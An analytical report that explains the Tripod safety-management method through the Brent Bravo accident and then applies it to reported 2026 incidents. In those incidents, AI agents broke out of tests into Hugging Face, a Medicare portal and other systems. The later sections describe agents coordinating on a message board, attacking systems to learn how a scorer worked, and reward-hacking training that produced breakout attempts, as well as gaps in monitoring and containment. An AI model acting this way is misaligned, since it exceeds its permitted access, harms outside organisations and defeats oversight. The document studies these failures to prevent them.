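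Accounts of the case often cite an internal audit that Shell carried out in 1999, which was not a Tripod-Delta exercise. The sheriff's determination, the main official record of the accident, describes other warnings but does not mention this audit, so the audit should not count as confirmed evidence that managers had known of these faults for four years.

A technician had found the leak in November 2002, when the hole in the pipe was one millimetre wide. Harris's *Fatal Accident Inquiry into Deaths of Sean Scott McCue*, the sheriff's determination of 2006, describes how a mechanic covered the hole with a piece of neoprene and two hose clips. This broke Shell's standards, because neoprene would probably deteriorate in contact with hydrocarbons. The onshore engineers who had to approve temporary repairs would have refused, but they had no record of a request. The platform's inspector recorded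 the patch in an offshore register that the engineers could not open on their own computers.

Over the next ten months, several people noticed the problem and passed it on:

- In February 2003 the inspector saw that the patch still had no approval number and wrote to a colleague onshore.
- In June somebody measured the pipe for a replacement section.
- On 17 August, during the annual shutdown, a gas alarm went off, and two technicians saw water spraying two or three feet from the patch. The control room decided to deal with it later.
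- On 21 August the operations supervisor wrote in his handover notes that the repair had failed and was "leaking badly".
- On 4 September an engineer onshore gave the new section the highest priority and asked for it within a month.

The platform had restarted on 22 August. Its manager did not know that the patch had leaked, because the latest inspection report described it as in good condition. He did know that an emergency shutdown valve had failed to close during testing. The valve had failed repeatedly over about three years. In July two reviewers had cancelled a repair order on the grounds that the valve itself worked, although the fault was in the mechanism meant to close it. The manager decided that the platform could start without it and made no written risk assessment.

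On 11 September McCue and Moncrieff went down to replace the old piece of rubber. They had no work permit, which would have required somebody to isolate and drain the pipe first. Crews commonly did small jobs without a permit under an unwritten exception called the "operations umbrella", but they disagreed about what it covered. When one of the clips came loose, fluid escaped through a hole that had grown to more than two centimetres across. The shutdown valve stayed open, which made the vapour cloud much larger. Both men died from inhaling the vapour.

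Harris found that a properly engineered repair, better management of the temporary one or a work permit might have prevented the accident. He also listed two defects in the system of work: the unclear limits of the operations umbrella and the lack of a risk assessment before the restart. In its statement on the determination, Britain's safety regulator (HSE, 2006) also attributed the deaths to management failings.

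In Tripod's terms, the weaknesses belong under maintenance management, communication, procedures and defences. A Tripod-Delta survey in the summer of 2003 would probably have produced adverse answers about all four. It might have shown managers that the patch and the valve were signs of a wider problem. But people on the platform already knew about both faults, and another report would have been of little use unless somebody with authority had a deadline for acting on it. A priority of "within one month" also did not keep people away from the pipe in the meantime.

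Shell's changes after the accident included repairs of both kinds. The company replaced the whole pipe with one made of corrosion-resistant material, which cured the symptom. It also made the operations supervisor responsible for the register of temporary repairs, required the engineers to approve each temporary repair in advance, and strictly limited how long one could stay in place. Those rules apply to pipework across Shell's UK facilities, including pipes that have not leaked yet.

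## Tripod Beta: tracing an accident back to general failure types

Tripod Beta is for accidents that have already happened. An investigator starts with an event such as the deaths on Brent Bravo, identifies the barriers that failed, traces each one back to a latent failure, and classifies that failure under one of the eleven general failure types. According to the Tripod Foundation's *The Tripod Beta user guide* (2023), an investigation establishes first what happened, then how, then why. The guide's term for a latent failure is "underlying cause".

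### What happened

The investigator first divides the accident into trios. Each trio has an agent (anything that could do harm), an object (the person or thing harmed) and an event (the resulting harm or change). Wolters Kluwer, which sells software for drawing the diagrams, compares a trio to an AND gate, a logic element that needs all its inputs to produce an output. A burn, for example, requires both a fire and a worker within reach of it.

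To check a trio, the investigator reads it as a sentence in the form "the agent acts on the object and results in the event." "Fire acts on a worker and results in a burned worker" passes, but "Carelessness acts on a worker" fails because carelessness is at most part of the explanation and belongs in the third step.

The event in one trio can be the agent or object in the next, so the trios form a tree. Most trees have two to five trios. A tree usually begins with the last normal event, since everything after that needs explaining, and it can continue past the injury to cover the emergency response.

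An investigator's findings depend on where the tree begins and ends. The Energy Institute's *Guidance on investigating and analysing human and organisational factors aspects of incidents* (2008) illustrates Tripod Beta with a vehicle that rolls over after its tyres hit the shoulder of the road. The driver hurts his back, and a badly organised rescue turns the injury into a permanent disability. Peuscher (2018), a board member of the Tripod Foundation, uses a similar accident in *Incident investigation from an industry's perspective*. His list of events starts earlier, with pressure on a dispatcher to deliver goods and a tired driver, and ends with the back injury. The first tree therefore has no place for the dispatcher, and the second leaves out an emergency team that took 75 minutes to set off and a shortage of control room operators caused by cost-cutting.

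### How it happened

For each trio, the investigator asks which barriers should have contained the agent, such as insulation on a hot pipe, and which should have protected the object, such as gloves. The investigator then marks each barrier as failed, missing or effective. A near miss normally has at least one effective barrier, unless luck alone prevented the harm. The Energy Institute also mentions inadequate barriers, such as a seat belt in a very fast crash, which work as intended but aren't enough.

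It isn't always obvious what counts as a barrier. Sklet (2006), in *Safety barriers*, points out that different sectors have no common terminology for them, even though legislation and standards require them. In its advice on medical investigations, the Energy Institute says that a barrier has to detect a problem, decide what to do about it and act. A diagnosis does only one of these, so it is not usually a barrier. The gas alarm that went off on Brent Bravo on 17 August 2003, more than three weeks before the fatal gas release, wasn't a complete barrier either. It detected gas near the leaking patch, but the control room put off dealing with it.

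### Why it happened

Each failed or missing barrier has its own causal path, which runs from an immediate cause through a precondition to a latent failure. The user guide defines an immediate cause as a human action or an unsafe situation that led to the barrier's failure. Wolters Kluwer always looks for a human act, but its examples include a wrong design decision. The immediate cause can therefore be something an engineer did in an office years earlier, which makes the term broader than "unsafe act". The latent failure must involve the organisation and have existed for some time.

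Peuscher shows how to trace such a path using an accident in which a ball valve released trapped pressure and killed a man working at height. The investigator first asks whether the workers knew that a closed ball valve can hold pressure, and whether they felt free to ask about it. The investigator then asks about the supervisors, for example whether they normally had all the pipework checked before issuing a work permit. Finally, the investigator asks whether senior managers had allowed enough time to prepare for the shutdown and had considered competence when they chose the contractor.

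Investigators can easily stop too soon. The Energy Institute describes a company whose accident form offered "lack of competence" and "inadequate procedures" as root causes. The Institute argues that the root cause is whatever deficiency in the system produced the poor competence or procedures. By this standard, the names of Tripod's general failure types, such as "training" and "procedures", are headings rather than root causes. A report that gives only the heading doesn't tell the manager what specifically to repair.

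### An invented accident, step by step

Suppose that a pump at a gas compressor station leaks oil onto a walkway one afternoon. That night an operator on her way to read a gauge slips on the oil. She breaks her wrist and hits her head on a railing, but her helmet protects her. The whole case is invented. The investigator's tree looks like this:

- Trio 1: pressurised oil (agent) acts on the walkway (object) and results in an oily walkway (event).
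  - Failed barrier: replacing the pump's seal before it wears out.
    - Immediate cause: the maintenance planner postponed the replacement by three months.
    - Precondition: he believed that the seal was nearly new.
    - Latent failure: the maintenance records do not show which parts crews have replaced.
    - General failure type: maintenance management.
  - Missing barrier: a drip tray under the pump.
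    - Immediate cause: the designer left the tray out of the drawings.
    - Precondition: she did not know that this model of pump tends to leak.
    - Latent failure: operating crews have no way to report problems to the design office.
    - General failure type: communication.
- Trio 2: the oily walkway (agent, and the event of trio 1) acts on the operator (object) and results in a fall and a broken wrist (event).
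  - Failed barrier: closing off the walkway after a spill.
    - Immediate cause: the day operator saw the oil but left the walkway open.
    - Precondition: he was rushing to finish his readings before the handover.
    - Latent failure: managers cut the overlap between shifts to save on wages, which left too little time for the work.
    - General failure type: incompatible goals.
- Trio 3: the railing (agent) acts on the operator's head (object) and could have resulted in a head injury (potential event).
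  - Effective barrier: the helmet.

Tripod investigators make recommendations about the barriers and the latent failures. The station needs a new seal, a drip tray and a closed walkway before work there is safe again. These measures deal with only one pump, while better maintenance records would help with every pump the company owns. The investigators don't recommend action on immediate causes, such as warning the day operator, because his replacement would have the same few minutes before the handover.

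### From tables at Shell to a published guide

The investigation method dates from around 1990, when it consisted of tables because its developers had no suitable program for drawing diagrams. After the Piper Alpha disaster and Lord Cullen's 1990 report on it, Shell set up a team to work with the Leiden and Manchester researchers on safety management systems and on safety cases, the documents in which an operator shows that its major hazards are under control. Windows 3.1, released in 1992, allowed the team to draw the researchers' theories on a screen, and it developed two programs, Tripod Beta and one for drawing bow ties. A bow tie is a diagram with a hazardous event in the middle, its possible causes on the left, its consequences on the right and barriers on both sides. By 1994, according to *Accident Investigation Using the Tripod Method*, Shell was including latent failures in an accident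 tree.

Shell transferred the copyright in Tripod Beta to the Tripod Foundation in 1998, the year the foundation began safeguarding the Tripod methods. The foundation is a Dutch non-profit organisation with seven volunteer board members, including Groeneweg. It accredits courses and investigators, and since 2012 it has worked with the Energy Institute, a British professional body for the energy industry. The current edition of the guide, version 6, is the Energy Institute's *Tripod Beta* (2023), published in April of that year. Software is now optional, according to the Tripod Foundation's *What is Tripod Beta?*, though the institute still described Tripod Beta as a software-based tool in 2008. *What is Tripod Beta?* strongly recommends basic training for all users, and a silver or gold course for anyone who will lead an investigation.

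One early user was SPDC, Shell's subsidiary in Nigeria. According to *Incident Analysis using the Root Cause (Tripod Beta) Methodology*, the company adopted the method because serious incidents were increasing and earlier investigations had stopped once they established that an incident had happened. The paper reports that "the advantages can be seen". This is a user's own judgement, and any improvement after a bad period could also be due to regression to the mean.

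### Adding up many investigations

Each tree explains a single accident, but a company can also count how often each general failure type appears in its trees over several years and compare the totals with the failure state profiles of its sites.

All eleven Tripod-Delta scores can be high at once, but each type's share of the latent failures found in a pool of accidents is a percentage of the same total, and the shares must add up to 100%. Suppose 30 investigations find 120 latent failures, of which 24 concern procedures and 12 concern training. If the company eliminates the problems with procedures, training rises from 10% of the total to 12.5%, although training itself has not changed. The order of the types is therefore a better basis for comparison than the percentages, and a count per million hours worked is a better way to follow each type over time.

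Small pools are also unreliable. With 120 latent failures and eleven types, each type averages about 11. Even if all the types were equally common, there would be roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one would reach 18. Latent failures from the same accident tend to be related, so the true uncertainty is larger.

If procedures have a bad profile score and also appear in many accidents, the company has two reasons to start there. If they have a bad score but appear in few accidents, the weakness may not have done any harm yet, or investigators may be recording it under another heading. It is more worrying if hardware scores well but keeps turning up in accidents, because the questionnaire is probably missing the kind of hardware that fails. For this comparison to be useful, investigators should not see the profile beforehand, since they would tend to find what it led them to expect.

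When accidents are pooled for analysis, minor ones can obscure the serious ones. The Energy Institute cites a ratio from Britain's safety regulator of one serious injury to about seven minor injuries and 189 accidents without injury. In a pool with those proportions, only 0.5% of cases would involve a serious injury. The institute's example of a minor accident is a cleaner who slipped on a wet mat in a platform's living quarters. Non-slip mats would prevent similar falls but not a gas leak. It makes sense to pool accidents by the harm they could have caused, so that a near miss with a gas leak counts among the major hazards and the cleaner's fall does not.

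The type of site matters too. In *Identification of hazard scenarios for a research environment*, de Bruin and Swuste (2006) set out to identify the hazard scenarios at an oil and gas company's research site. Researchers often build new equipment for an experiment, so design would probably come up more often at such a site than on a platform that has run the same plant for twenty years. A high count for design would not necessarily mean that the site's designers were worse. The company would have to compare the count with those from other research sites.

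Accidents can also be usefully grouped by the job or the unsafe act instead of by general failure type. Peuscher lists four subjects that recurred in fatal accidents at Shell between 1998 and 2008: work at height, entry into confined spaces, isolation of equipment and seat belts. He reports that fatal incidents then fell by 75% in three years and by more than 90% after ten, and calls this the industry's most successful example of learning from incidents. The figures have no comparison group, and much else at Shell may have changed over ten years, but the example supports Reason's concession that some familiar unsafe acts respond to programmes aimed directly at them.

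### Comparisons with other methods

The Energy Institute's 2008 review covers 28 methods and draws on published literature and interviews with their users and developers. The table gives the review's main points on five of the methods and on STAMP, which the review describes separately because it did not seem to be mainstream in the petroleum industry.

| Method | What the investigator does | Limits and requirements |
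|---|---|---|
| 5 Whys | Asks why repeatedly until there is a root cause or the evidence runs out | Users need to know what a root cause is in order to know when to stop |
| Events and causal factors charting | Draws the events in sequence, with the conditions that affected them | Does not identify root causes |
| TRACEr | Classifies errors of perception, memory, judgement and action | Untrained users may find the concepts unfamiliar |
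| Why-Because Analysis | Links each fact to the facts that caused it | The test of whether each link is logical is optional |
| Tripod Beta | Works back from failed barriers to latent failures | Only trained analysts should use it, and it offers no ready-made solutions |
| STAMP | Models the whole system and how hazards affect it | It could be difficult to use, and the model may be incomplete |

The review concluded that none of the methods was ideal. The institute later called Tripod Beta a "gold standard" in its description of the 2023 guide, but by then it was the guide's publisher. The earlier review had ties to Tripod too, since Shell helped pay for the institute's technical work and Robin Bryden, then at Shell and now on the Tripod Foundation's board, belonged to the group that commissioned the review. The review is useful for learning what each method offers, but it doesn't show which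 one finds the most causes or leads to the best repairs.

A more basic question is whether two trained investigators would draw the same tree. The Leiden thesis that the ILO Encyclopaedia cites for reliable classification concerns sets of about ten similar accidents, so it is weak evidence that investigators would agree on a single tree. In the invented accident, a second investigator could put the missing drip tray under design and the shorter overlap between shifts under organisation. He might also add housekeeping after finding that the pump had been leaking for months and the day operator had stopped noticing the oil. The two investigators' totals would then differ even though both had the facts right.

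In a fairly simple test, several trained investigators would work separately from the same file of statements and records. The researchers would have to measure both whether the investigators found the same latent failures and whether they put them under the same headings. If two investigators found eight latent failures each and only four were the same, they would agree on a third of the twelve found between them, even if they put those four under identical headings. Researchers who measured only agreement on headings would miss this.

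### Knowing how it ended

An investigator who knows that the operator slipped tends to see the planner's decision about the seal as a mistake. But the planner may have postponed forty jobs that month, and postponing the other thirty-nine may have done no harm. Peuscher warns that hindsight makes it easy to blame the last person involved, and points out that many people made errors earlier. This warning is fair to the worker, but hindsight also makes it easy to blame a manager. The rule that every failed barrier has a human act behind it adds to the problem, because the investigator has to keep looking until he finds one.

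Tripod's defenders can reply that a barrier counts as failed only if it should have been in place and working. This is a good answer if the standard existed before the accident. The neoprene patch on Brent Bravo broke Shell's own standards from the day the mechanic fitted it, so people could have recognised the failure before the deaths. The answer is weaker for missing barriers, because people often recognise that they needed a barrier, such as a drip tray, only after somebody has slipped.

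Investigators can use a test from Why-Because Analysis. They ask whether the accident would still have happened without the supposed cause, and remove the link if it would. This can exclude a bad procedure that had nothing to do with the accident, but it can't show that a real cause is dangerous in general.

To do that, the investigator needs cases where nothing went wrong, which the 1987 shipping study lacked. The Energy Institute describes a power cut in London in August 2003 that affected 410,000 customers. Contractors had installed a protective relay with the wrong rating, and nobody had noticed for two years. The company then checked about 40,000 similar relays and found no other faulty ones. The engineers who commissioned the equipment also had suitable training and experience. An investigator who looked only at the failed relay might have blamed training, but the wider check didn't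 support that. The check also didn't prove that the company had no latent failure, and after two years the investigators could no longer establish why the error had happened.

A Tripod investigator could do something similar with little extra work. After the accident at the compressor station, he could check the maintenance records for twenty other pumps and the shift overlap at two other stations. If the other pumps have equally poor records but are in good condition, he should be less confident that the records were the problem. Profiles from before the accident would also help, since the crews answered the questions without knowing what would happen.

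### Accidents in which every part works

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who developed STAMP, has a different objection. She argues that models based on chains of events lead investigators to look for something that failed, so they miss accidents caused by interactions among parts that all work as designed.

Suppose a gas compressor has two automatic controllers. One opens a valve to circulate gas when the flow drops too low. This prevents surge, in which gas rushes backwards and can wreck the machine. The other saves fuel by slowing the compressor whenever that valve opens. The slower speed reduces the flow, so the first controller opens the valve further and the second slows the compressor again, until it surges. Both controllers have met their specifications and will pass a test afterwards.

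Tripod Beta is less limited than the word "chain" suggests, because its trios can branch and it allows for missing barriers. An investigator could record that nobody tested the two controllers together, that engineers had approved each one separately, and that the company had made no one responsible for how they would interact. That is a latent failure under organisation. The method can therefore represent the accident once somebody understands it.

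Leveson's objection still holds for the work before this. Asking which barrier failed does little to help an investigator discover the interaction, since every barrier he inspects turns out to be sound. A tree also can't show loops, such as one in which each controller's response causes the other's. An analyst using STAMP would model the two controllers and their effects on each other from the start, and so would be more likely to see the interaction.

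Despite that advantage, the Energy Institute has doubts about how easy STAMP is to use and whether its models are complete. Modeling the whole compressor station would be a lot of work just to explain a fall on an oily walkway. If the parts pass their tests but the accident remains unexplained, the investigator should first work out how the parts affected one another, and then use Tripod Beta to find out why the company had not noticed.

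## Organisational failures in the AI developers' incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, the American AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Neither company used Tripod to investigate, but both described decisions about tests, monitoring and warnings that may contain latent failures.

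### Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal test of hacking skills broke into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The main accounts of the causes are two OpenAI documents published on the same day, the *OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

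Some of the causes lay in how OpenAI set up the test. Its 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. OpenAI let some agents work on a task for far longer than its products allow. It also left out its product safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they shared a login to an internal service, where they began leaving messages for one another.

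OpenAI already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it had mainly used this on internal coding work and did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

Staff had several warnings before that:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed that agents had reached the internet without permission.
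- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to the test and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out the shared service, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI blocked the known weakness, rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on 7 July.

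The leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. OpenAI says in its post that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident, and that some of these warnings "should" have led to an earlier response, but in the technical report it says only that they "could" have. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) takes the harsher view that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

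### Anthropic's outside tests

On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during an outside organisation's test. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), someone had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic says it relied largely on the environment's configuration to contain the models, but also needed clear limits in the instructions, a check that the environment was sealed, and monitoring that allowed intervention.

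The instructions also misled the models by stating that there was no internet access, and in one test the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. The biggest gap was in tests run by outside organisations.

Anthropic suspects that training was part of the cause. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, so a task it can pass by cheating teaches it to cheat. By spring 2026 the company was producing practice tasks faster than it could check them. It froze changes for about a month in April and found faults in more than 10% of the tasks. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty tasks in use for longer.

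Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute to the three incidents, because they happened in a third party's environment. That is reasonable if "internal security" means only the protection of its own systems. But in Tripod's terms, the open connection is only the immediate cause. Anthropic had decided to supply models without their usual safeguards and could have set conditions for their use. It has since asked its testing partners to check every environment before use, confirm that tasks are solvable, state the limits of each test and monitor it continuously. It doesn't say which of these it had required before.

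A fourth incident involved the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. On 4 August the institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test. The model's internet access was intentional, so a check for an accidental connection would not have helped. Anthropic says little else about the organisational causes.

### The Medicare portal

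In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending for an internal test gained access to non-public data in a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. Most of what is publicly known about organisational causes concerns how long it took to tell the Australian government.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November. The agent entered the portal on 19 June, Australian time, and OpenAI had documented the incident internally by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and rated the incident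 low impact. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident on 19 September.

That was 92 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident and at least another 29 to report it, and the last nine days passed inside the Australian government. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to both the delay and the use of a public mailbox.

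At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said OpenAI had learned to inform people even when it had only partial information. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

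### The causes by general failure type

The companies did not sort these causes into Tripod's types. The table's groupings are an interpretation, and another analyst could reasonably choose different headings. "Inferred" marks a weakness that the company has not described directly but that its explanations or planned repairs suggest.

| Type | Hugging Face | Anthropic's outside tests | Medicare portal |
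|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Tasks that no model had solved; one login for many agents | Misleading instructions; a fictional target with a real website's name | None stated |
| Maintenance management | Faulty training tasks that staff had not repaired | Training tasks produced faster than staff could check them (a suspected cause) | None stated |
| Procedures | No clear rules for escalating warnings or approving a restart (inferred) | No adequate process for checking that a test was sealed | No rule to notify others before the facts were complete (inferred) |
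| Housekeeping | Known warning signs that staff left unresolved for weeks | None stated | None stated |
| Incompatible goals | Security against usefulness in the test environment | Speed against checking in the production of training tasks (inferred) | Certainty against speed in notifying others |
| Communication | Leaders unaware of what other staff had seen | None stated | Notice to a public mailbox; slow relay within the government |
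| Organisation | Unclear authority to stop a test (inferred) | Unclear division of checks between Anthropic and its partner (inferred) | None stated |
| Defences | No monitoring of the agents' reasoning during the tests | Reliance on one layer of protection; little live monitoring | Discovery of the breach only in a later review |

Nothing in the companies' accounts falls clearly under hardware, training or error-enforcing conditions. The on-call staff who let the test continue on 27 June may have been tired or lacked the right training, but OpenAI mentions neither.

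The entries for incompatible goals also contain little detail. OpenAI says in its technical report that its controls balanced security against usefulness, given what it knew about the threat. Anthropic says that its production of training tasks outpaced its checks, but does not say who set the pace or why. The clearest conflict is in Kwon's testimony, since OpenAI could not both wait for complete facts and warn Australia promptly.

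Neither company says that a release date or a competitor influenced a decision before an incident. Schedules clearly mattered to OpenAI afterwards, because it said the pause in its training was costly and caused delays. A Tripod investigator would ask early on whether anybody was waiting for the test results when OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July.

### Tracing the restart on 7 July

The Hugging Face incident is best traced from the restart, because these tests could not have led to the break-in if they had stayed off. Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented it, because OpenAI could have started another run later, and the model behind most of the attack had also been in training while agents were using the first message board.

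- Failed or missing barrier: a review to keep the tests off until OpenAI understood what the agents had done.
  - Immediate cause: OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July.
  - Precondition: the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance.
  - Latent failure: staff who had seen the earlier warnings had no dependable way to get them to these leaders (inferred).
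  - General failure type: communication.

The immediate cause and the precondition come from OpenAI's own account, but the latent failure is less certain. OpenAI plans clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve a restart. This suggests the old rules were unclear, but a company may also tighten rules that people had ignored.

OpenAI doesn't say whether the team that noticed the problem in May reported it, what instructions the on-call staff had in June, or who approved the restart. If the May team told nobody, the company needs a better way to pass on warnings. If it told a manager who had no power to stop the tests, the problem falls under organisation, and if somebody restarted the tests to meet a deadline, it falls under incompatible goals. OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing the processes that had shaped its response.

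The case resembles the restart of Brent Bravo, where staff also had information that did not reach the person in charge.

### What recurs, and how far to trust it

The clearest common weakness is that both developers monitored their tests less thoroughly than other work, even though they deliberately ran models without the usual safeguards in those tests. OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal coding, and Anthropic says its effort to improve monitoring "missed" evaluations. Both also had trouble with tasks that a model could not complete honestly, and staff at both misjudged warnings.

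These similarities are weaker evidence than they would be if the two companies had investigated independently. OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search for incidents of its own, and Anthropic published its account of the causes five days after OpenAI's report. Anthropic may have found the same weaknesses partly because it knew where to look.

A shared testing partner would be another reason not to count the incidents separately, since one badly configured environment could cause trouble for several developers. But there is little good evidence that the developers shared a partner. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, published on a personal website, reports that OpenAI described incidents involving the UK AI Security Institute and the outside tester Irregular as separate from the Hugging Face case. It does not establish whose models were involved in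 those incidents, and Anthropic's post does not name the partner in its three incidents.

The number of incidents a company knows about also depends on how hard it searches, so a developer that reports fewer may be safer or may have looked less carefully. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs. By the October hearing, it had told more than 100 organisations about security incidents involving its agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company was reviewing tests back to November 2025.

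The companies wrote most of the record themselves. The main outside review of the Hugging Face case is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand full records of agents' work. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, but METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted.

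METR knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outside researchers again. It says this affected some of its judgements in drafting and editing, although it stands by its conclusions. The review's scope matters more for Tripod. It covered what the agents did but excluded OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs, so the independent evidence is mostly about the unsafe acts. The evidence about latent failures comes from OpenAI, which may have created them.

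There is also little to compare these cases with. Anthropic checked its recent internal tests and found several badly configured environments that models had made use of, but none had led to a break-in elsewhere. Misconfigured tests are worth fixing, but the published accounts don't show how much they raise the chance of an incident. OpenAI doesn't say how many alarms like the one on 27 June its staff had correctly dismissed.

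### An AI agent in place of the worker

An AI agent that leaves its test and enters another company's systems fits most of Tripod's definition of an unsafe act. It is doing the work, its action has an immediate effect, and it exceeds the limits of its task. Before joining the attack, some agents wrote in their reasoning that it was outside their task.

Tripod's idea of preconditions also applies well to these incidents. METR found that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They believed that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating, but OpenAI had not built that check. Such ignorance of how a system works is one of Tripod's standard preconditions. The instructions in Anthropic's tests, which wrongly stated that the model had no internet access, had much the same effect as a faulty display in a control room.

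The evidence for some preconditions is better than in most industrial accidents, because researchers can also see the runs in which nothing went wrong. Of the test tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved. A task in this group was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700. The difference doesn't show whether agents turned to the board because the tasks were impossible or only because they were hard.

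Researchers can also repeat an agent's task with one condition changed. An investigator on an oil platform can't rerun a fitter's job to see whether a clearer manual would have changed what the fitter did. In early experiments, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to attack systems outside the test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the instructions and software from its products. Anthropic is rerunning its models with changes to the test environment.

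The comparison with a worker is limited because managers can't control what goes on in a worker's head, whereas an AI developer chooses its model's training and so has much more influence over how it behaves. In an experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 practice tasks that allowed cheating. In simulated tests, the model tried to break out and attack other systems, while the version from before this training did not go nearly as far. The experiment shows that faulty training tasks can produce such behaviour, but not that they caused the July incidents.

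A model's tendency to cheat is therefore best classed as a precondition, and the decision to train it on unchecked tasks as the latent failure. An investigation that stops at "the model was misaligned", meaning that it acted against its developer's intentions, is no more useful than one that blames a careless worker. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations to establish an agent's "motives" and how the conditions of its training and deployment produced them. An investigator using Tripod would also ask who chose those conditions, and why.

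Tripod treats an accident as an unusual combination of causes, but developers run these tests many thousands of times. If each run had a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, 20,000 independent runs would have an 86% chance of finding it at least once. The runs in July were not independent, because the agents told one another what they had found. Of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the main message board, about 700 joined the attack, while some others read the messages and refused.

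An AI agent can also be the "agent" in a Tripod Beta trio. OpenAI's AI agents were both the hazard that the barriers had to contain and the actors who broke the rules. It makes more sense for an investigation of the developer to treat them as the hazard and look for a human decision behind each failed barrier. Otherwise the investigator could explain the whole incident by the agents' behaviour without asking who restarted the tests.

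## How a Tripod-Delta check of an AI developer could be built

Outside examiners of AI developers mostly inspect documents, records and model behaviour. By late 2026 some could also talk to staff, usually about a particular model or risk. In a Tripod-Delta check, everyone who does the work would answer factual questions about what has happened in their own team.

### What outside examiners check

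Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. From 2028, each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. An independent auditor must check every year whether the company has complied. Neither California nor New York requires such audits, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a comparison of the three states by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

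The Illinois auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have the power to do the job. A Tripod investigator would want to know this too. The Act gives the auditor a right to see materials but doesn't mention interviews. An auditor who follows ordinary practice will probably speak to some staff anyway.

Large developers must give employees who deal with the risk of serious incidents a separate, anonymous way to report concerns. They must send the employee monthly updates and inform officers and directors every quarter. This applies only if the employee believes there is a specific and substantial danger to the public, or a breach of the Act. Someone who notices that nobody has responded to an alert could rarely claim either.

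California passed two laws about auditors. SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" that assess the risks of AI systems (GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). No developer has to hire one, and the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls the framework voluntary. The companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029 (CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026). After that, auditors must register before carrying out an audit covered by the law, and they may not audit a company if they have a financial or other interest that would impair their independence.

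The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed in September 2026, is also voluntary. According to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company will have an outside auditor or evaluator assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", and an independent committee of its board will receive the results. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord does not name a common auditor or a single testing method.

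Evaluators inside the companies are closest to daily work. METR (2025) interviewed key employees and read unpublished documents when it reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by the company's models. Anthropic has since given six METR researchers laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the company encourages staff to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues, and METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's practices and incidents without the company's approval.

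OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the AI commentator Mowshowitz, quotes terms that allow the assessors to talk to the researchers and engineers responsible for the work. But they will mainly examine technical subjects, such as misbehaviour in one large training run or the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Mowshowitz objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

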